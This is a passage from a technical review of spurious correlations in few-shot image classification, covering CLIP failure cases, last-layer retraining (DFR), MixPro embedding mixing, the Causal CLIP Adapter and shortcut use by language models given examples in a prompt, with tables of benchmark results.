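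Prompts also introduce errors. *From What to How* (2025) looked for internal components of CLIP that contribute more than expected to confident predictions of an ImageNet class, checked by hand what each one responds to, and found more than 220 failure cases. Some were spurious visual correlations, but others came from ambiguous words ("crane" can be a bird or a machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", or text in the image. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling true members of a class from spurious lookalikes, but much worse with ambiguous words and text in images. Larger CLIP models did better overall, and more detailed prompts helped, especially with text in images.

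*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of CLIP's drop in performance on the CounterAnimals benchmark to viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. The benchmark's results had seemed to show that CLIP fails mainly because of unusual backgrounds. The study masked groups of related pixels, measured how CLIP's predictions changed, and used a segmentation model to separate animal from background.

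Training on labelled images can reintroduce the shortcut even if the original prompt was harmless. Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with trainable vectors, which can adapt to grass as easily as to dogs. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) tries to prevent this by using the model itself to infer each image's context from text descriptions, then giving more weight to the groups that the classifier gets wrong. The method depends on these inferences being correct. The paper reports worst-group accuracy and the gap between that and overall accuracy, which are more informative here than the average accuracy usually reported for few-shot adaptation.

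### Retraining only the last layer

DFR, which produced several of the results in the previous section, is the simplest way to choose among existing features. It retrains the final layer on balanced data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, DFR keeps every image from the smallest group, samples the same number from each of the other groups, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. It repeats this with ten random samples and averages the weights.

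The method works because the network has usually already learned the object's features. Networks trained on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds appear on their expected land or water background, reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same kind of birds against plain grey. When every training bird was on its expected background, accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary images but stayed at 94% on grey. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave 95.5%. The networks learned the bird's features almost equally well in all three cases, and the errors on ordinary images arose because the final layer gave the background too much weight.

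These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably supplied some of the bird features. In experiments without pretraining, a new final layer could still recover most of the object information, except when a very easy cue matched the label perfectly and the object was much harder to learn. Strong pretraining makes that exception less likely but cannot rule it out for objects that are rare in the pretraining data.

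The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The first two datasets contain images and the last two contain text.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

DFR matched or nearly matched Group DRO on three of the four, although Group DRO trains the whole network with context labels for every training image. As with LISA, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell, here from 98.1% to 94.2%.

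On Waterbirds, a network's class scores for an image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone, which also supports the additive model behind the two-coordinate example. In such a network, the test-time swaps suggested earlier should cancel most of the background's effect.

DFR is not a few-shot method, however. It needs context labels and enough images to estimate a weight for each useful feature. With two images per class, a background found in half of all images has a one-in-eight chance of separating the two classes perfectly, and the new layer can then fit the training images as well with the background as with the object.

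### Mixing source and target embeddings

In *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023) try to make last-layer retraining work with so few images. They assume a large labelled source dataset from the old setting and a few labelled target images from the new one. Both settings have the same classes, so the task is few-shot adaptation to a new setting, not learning new classes.

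Their method, MixPro, combines feature vectors (embeddings) and never touches the pixels. It pairs every source image $x_i^s$ with a random target image $x_j^t$ of the same class and computes

$$\tilde{z}_i = (1-s)\,f(x_i^s) + s\,f(x_j^t)$$

where $f$ is the frozen encoder. Unlike in mixup, the weight $s$ is fixed and the label stays the same. MixPro then trains a linear classifier on the mixed vectors.

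If the dogs and boats are the source data, and class and background are unrelated in the target data, the spurious covariance between label and context falls from 0.8 to $0.8(1-s)$. The next table shows what a least-squares predictor learns with unlimited images from both settings. "Pooled" means training on the two sets of unmixed vectors together, with equal total weight.

| Training vectors | Accuracy, usual pairing | Accuracy, unusual pairing |
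|---|---|---|
| Source only | 99.9% | 11.1% |
| Mixed, $s$ = 0.5 | 94.4% | 66.0% |
| Pooled | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| Target only | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Mixing is meant for cases where there are too few target images to trust. With unlimited target images it is a poor choice, since the target data alone give a predictor that ignores the background. But four images described by a thousand features can be separated in countless ways, most of which rely on chance differences between the images. Lowering $s$ shrinks those differences by replacing part of each target vector with information from a large dataset, but it also keeps more of the old correlation. The best $s$ should therefore fall as the number of target images falls, and Xue and colleagues found this on real datasets.

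### What the theory covers

The first of two theorems compares MixPro with PRO², an earlier method that uses source data to find a small set of useful directions in feature space, then trains on the target images using only those directions. In the theorem's example, each source vector encodes the label in direction $v_1$ or $v_2$, and each target vector encodes it in $v_2$ or $v_3$. PRO² discards $v_3$ because it is unrelated to the label in the source data, and so fails on half of the target images. MixPro uses all three directions and has almost no error if the noise is small.

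In the proof, MixPro's classifier has a weight of 1 on each of the three directions, including $v_1$, which contains only noise in the target data. This is harmless because the theorem assumes the noise is tiny. If $v_1$ were a background that pointed to the wrong class in the target data, the same weight would cause errors. So the theorem, which is about adding useful features, gives no reason to think that MixPro removes obsolete ones.

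The second theorem does deal with a spurious correlation. Its setup has an object feature, a context feature and many noise features, much like the dogs and boats. The theorem gives an exact formula for the squared error on the target data. This error is lowest at an intermediate $s$, so mixing source and target data works better than using either alone.

In this model, mixing source and target data gives a lower squared error than training on target data alone, but slightly lower accuracy. With the dogs-and-boats correlation, a noise level of 4 relative to the number of target images, and a weight penalty of 0.1, the squared error is 0.88 and the accuracy 59% with source data only, 0.71 and 83% at $s$ = 0.7, and 0.73 and 84% with target data only. Training on the target alone puts much of the weight on accidental features, which increases the squared error by pushing predictions for new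 images towards zero, but leaves them on the correct side of it.

The model probably leaves out the most important problem with learning from two or four images, which is that both labelled dogs may happen to be on grass and both boats on water. It has no such tasks because the number of target images grows without limit (though more slowly than the number of features). Source data could help in such a task, because they contain some dogs on water.

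### Results by number of target images

Xue and colleagues tested MixPro on eight datasets with 2 to 16 target images per class. Three have known spurious correlations: Waterbirds, UrbanCars (urban and country cars, with matching backgrounds and nearby objects) and bFFHQ (young and old faces, where age is correlated with gender). The other five have a domain shift, for example from photographs and cartoons to sketches, or from one hospital to another.

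Within each comparison, all methods used the same encoder, either a large vision transformer used without further training or a ResNet-50 first fine-tuned on the source data. MixPro performed best on average, with a mean advantage of 4.3% with two target images per class and 3.9% with four. Its advantage over DFR, which uses only the target images, was clearest with two images per class.

The same trend is clearer in a separate comparison on sketches, where MixPro's lead over a method that adapts the network's normalisation layers shrank as the number of target images grew. With a smaller network, MixPro scored 75.4% against 72.5% with one target image per class, 77.1% against 76.7% with five, and 79.5% against 79.4% with ten.

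The Waterbirds, UrbanCars and bFFHQ scores may not be evidence of invariance, because each is an average over two kinds of target. In the first, all combinations of class and context are equally common. The second contains only the unusual combinations, such as waterbirds on land, in both the few labelled images and the test images, so a classifier that learned "land means waterbird" would do very well. In the earlier example, the covariance between label and context becomes $0.8(1-s) - s$, which is zero at $s$ = 0.44 and negative for larger $s$. A high score on the second target shows that the classifier adapted to the new pairing, perhaps by learning the opposite shortcut.

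Most of the benefit may also come from the general direction from one class to another in the source data, rather than from the large mixed dataset. A simpler version of MixPro mixes each target vector with the average source vector of its class, so it needs only one source vector per class. It did slightly worse than the full method but better than all the others. The averages lose the variety of the source images but keep the direction between classes, which a few target images can estimate only roughly.

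The comparison lacks a classifier trained on pooled source and target vectors, with the balance between them tuned as carefully as $s$. Of the main competitors, DFR and mixup use no source data when they train the classifier, and PRO² and a related method use it only to find directions. Without the pooled classifier as a control, we can't separate the effect of averaging vectors from the effect of having source data. In the idealised table, pooling removed a little more of the shortcut than mixing, though the order could easily be different with two target images per class.

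The main results also depend on a large validation set from the target setting, which a few-shot user would not have. Xue and colleagues repeated the experiment on five datasets using only the few target images to tune each method. Accuracy mostly dropped by less than 10%, and MixPro still outperformed the other methods.

### Separating features instead of mixing them

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a different method, the Causal CLIP Adapter, in *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*. They argue that each CLIP feature mixes underlying factors such as content and style, so a classifier with few labels must first separate them, which takes many weights. If each factor had its own coordinate, the classifier would need only a few weights.

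They find the factors with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. The theory, from *Beyond DAGs* (2024), implies that CLIP's feature vector $z'$ is a linear function of the true factors $z$, $z' = Az + c$, where $A$ is a rotation (or reflection). ICA can then recover the factors, up to their order and scale, if they are independent and at most one is normally distributed.

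The adapter builds on Tip-Adapter, which stores the features of the labelled images and lets the most similar ones vote on a query's class. It works as follows:

1. Run ICA once on the CLIP features of 100,000 ImageNet images, which gives a matrix $U$ for use on every dataset.
2. Average the features of ten altered views of each labelled image and multiply the result by $U$.
3. Transform the query in the same way and compare it with the labelled images.
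4. Add the votes to the scores from CLIP's text vectors and from a module that combines image and text features.

The fine-tuned version also trains the text vectors and a square matrix applied to the stored features, with a penalty that favours zeros. The encoders stay frozen.

ICA's independence assumption makes it least reliable when features are spuriously correlated, because it always returns uncorrelated components. If dogs and grass are correlated in the ImageNet sample, one component cannot represent "dog" and another "grass", because those components would be correlated. Even if ICA separated the two perfectly, it would not identify grass as the non-causal component. That would still have to be inferred from the labelled images, and a single image of a dog on grass is not enough to infer it.

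It is also unclear how much ICA itself contributes. The similarity between two transformed vectors is $xUU^\top x'^\top$. If $U$ were only a rotation, as the theory suggests, $UU^\top$ would be the identity and no similarity would change. In practice, ICA usually whitens the data first, rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance, and then searches for a rotation. This rotation does not change the similarities either, so any effect on the votes before fine-tuning must come from the rescaling. During fine-tuning, the rotation matters mainly through the penalty that favours zeros. Testing a version with whitening but no ICA would show whether independent components matter.

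Jiang and colleagues removed ICA entirely and measured average accuracy on 11 datasets:

| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ICA | 66.00 | 68.62 | 72.10 | 74.84 | 77.60 |
| Without ICA | 64.94 | 67.26 | 70.34 | 72.86 | 75.95 |
| Difference | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.98 | 1.65 |

The transformation helps consistently, but the gain is smallest with one image, where it should be largest if the benefit came from saving scarce labels.

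To test performance under distribution shift, they trained on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 56.13 | 45.61 | 19.13 |
| Tip-Adapter | 61.80 | 54.36 | 35.71 |
| Causal CLIP Adapter | 63.00 | 55.39 | 36.60 |
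| Tip-Adapter, fine-tuned | 65.45 | 56.85 | 35.00 |
| Causal CLIP Adapter, fine-tuned | 66.04 | 57.32 | 35.87 |

Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned adapter beats fine-tuned Tip-Adapter by 0.59 points on ImageNet and by 0.47 and 0.87 points on the two shifted datasets. Without fine-tuning, the leads are 1.20 points on ImageNet and 1.03 and 0.89 on the shifted datasets. They conclude that separating the features makes the model more robust, but the adapter looks like a slightly better classifier on all three datasets. Neither shifted dataset changes which backgrounds accompany which classes, so only the theory supports calling the adapter "causal".

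Fine-tuning raised both adapters' accuracy on ImageNet by 3 to 4 points but lowered their accuracy on drawings by about 0.7 points. The linear classifier, which does not use CLIP's text encoder, lost far more. Text vectors seem to protect against becoming too specialised in the labelled photographs.

### Examples and instructions in a prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. These examples serve as the support set, and a word that appears in all the positive examples and none of the negative ones is as ambiguous as the grass behind the dog. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) studied this in classification and information-extraction tasks. The models tended to use shortcuts in the examples, and larger models did so more than smaller ones.

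A larger model may be better at picking up any pattern in its prompt, including a spurious one. Stronger image networks had a similar problem with the lion on yellow grass. The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the trend with size may not hold for current ones.

Instructions can help a little when the shortcut comes from pretraining. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images, without giving them labelled examples. GPT-4o answered 80.48% of questions correctly on images without a spurious cue but only 16.13% on the benchmark's core set of misleading images. Guessing would give about 41% on that set, so its questions probably mislead such models reliably, and the score does not estimate how often GPT-4o fails in ordinary use.

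Asking the models to reason step by step made hardly any difference. A second prompt included a warning about spurious features and an instruction to describe any that were present and answer without relying on them. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 41.94% on the core set and lowered it slightly, to 78.55%, on the ordinary images. The best model with this prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 51.61% on the core set. Describing a misleading cue evidently does not stop a model from using it. Newer models have long since replaced all of these.

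### What augmentation adds to a strong encoder

Many comparisons between old and new few-shot methods cannot answer this question because the encoders differ. If a classifier built on CLIP beats PatchMix on miniImageNet, the most likely reason is that CLIP was trained on millions of captioned images, very possibly including the "novel" classes, while PatchMix's network was trained on 64 classes. Methods that share an encoder can still differ in the data they use. The Causal CLIP Adapter and Tip-Adapter both use CLIP, but only the Causal CLIP Adapter uses another 100,000 images, for its ICA step.

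The cleanest evidence comes from *Last Layer Re-Training*, which used the nine-class images of *Noise or Signal*. It froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a final layer on 45,000 original photographs. This classifier was 92% accurate on objects against black backgrounds but 86% accurate on objects against random backgrounds. Retraining the layer on images with swapped backgrounds clearly improved accuracy on random backgrounds without changing the encoder. Retraining on both original and swapped images kept nearly all of the accuracy on original photographs, whereas training a whole network on swapped images alone did not.

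The same retraining improved results only slightly on paintings, toys and other renditions of the objects, and only when it used all of the training images. Swapping backgrounds helped when the backgrounds changed and did little for other kinds of shift, as expected if it works by reducing the use of context. But 45,000 images is far more than the one or five per class typical of few-shot learning.

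MixPro is the best evidence that combining examples still helps with few images when every method uses the same strong encoder. Its advantage shrinks as the number of target images grows, and how much of it comes from mixing is uncertain. MixPro also needs a large source dataset with the same classes, which a user with one photograph of each of five new classes does not have.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) is better designed to isolate the effect of training for invariance. It gives CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP 2, an extra stage of training to reduce their dependence on backgrounds, using 5,000 images from CUB, the collection that also supplies the birds in Waterbirds. Extra bird pictures alone could improve the features, so the experiments include, besides a linear classifier on the original encoder, a control that receives the same data and amount of computation but trains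 with the ordinary classification loss.

Until experiments of this kind cover one-shot tasks with new classes, the main reason to use augmentation with a strong encoder is to supply counterexamples that the labelled images lack. If those images already show each class in varied settings, retraining the last layer achieves much of what augmentation could. But if every labelled dog stands on grass, reweighting even good features cannot show that the grass is irrelevant. Replacing the background can, as can a text prompt if the captions used in pretraining did not have the same bias.
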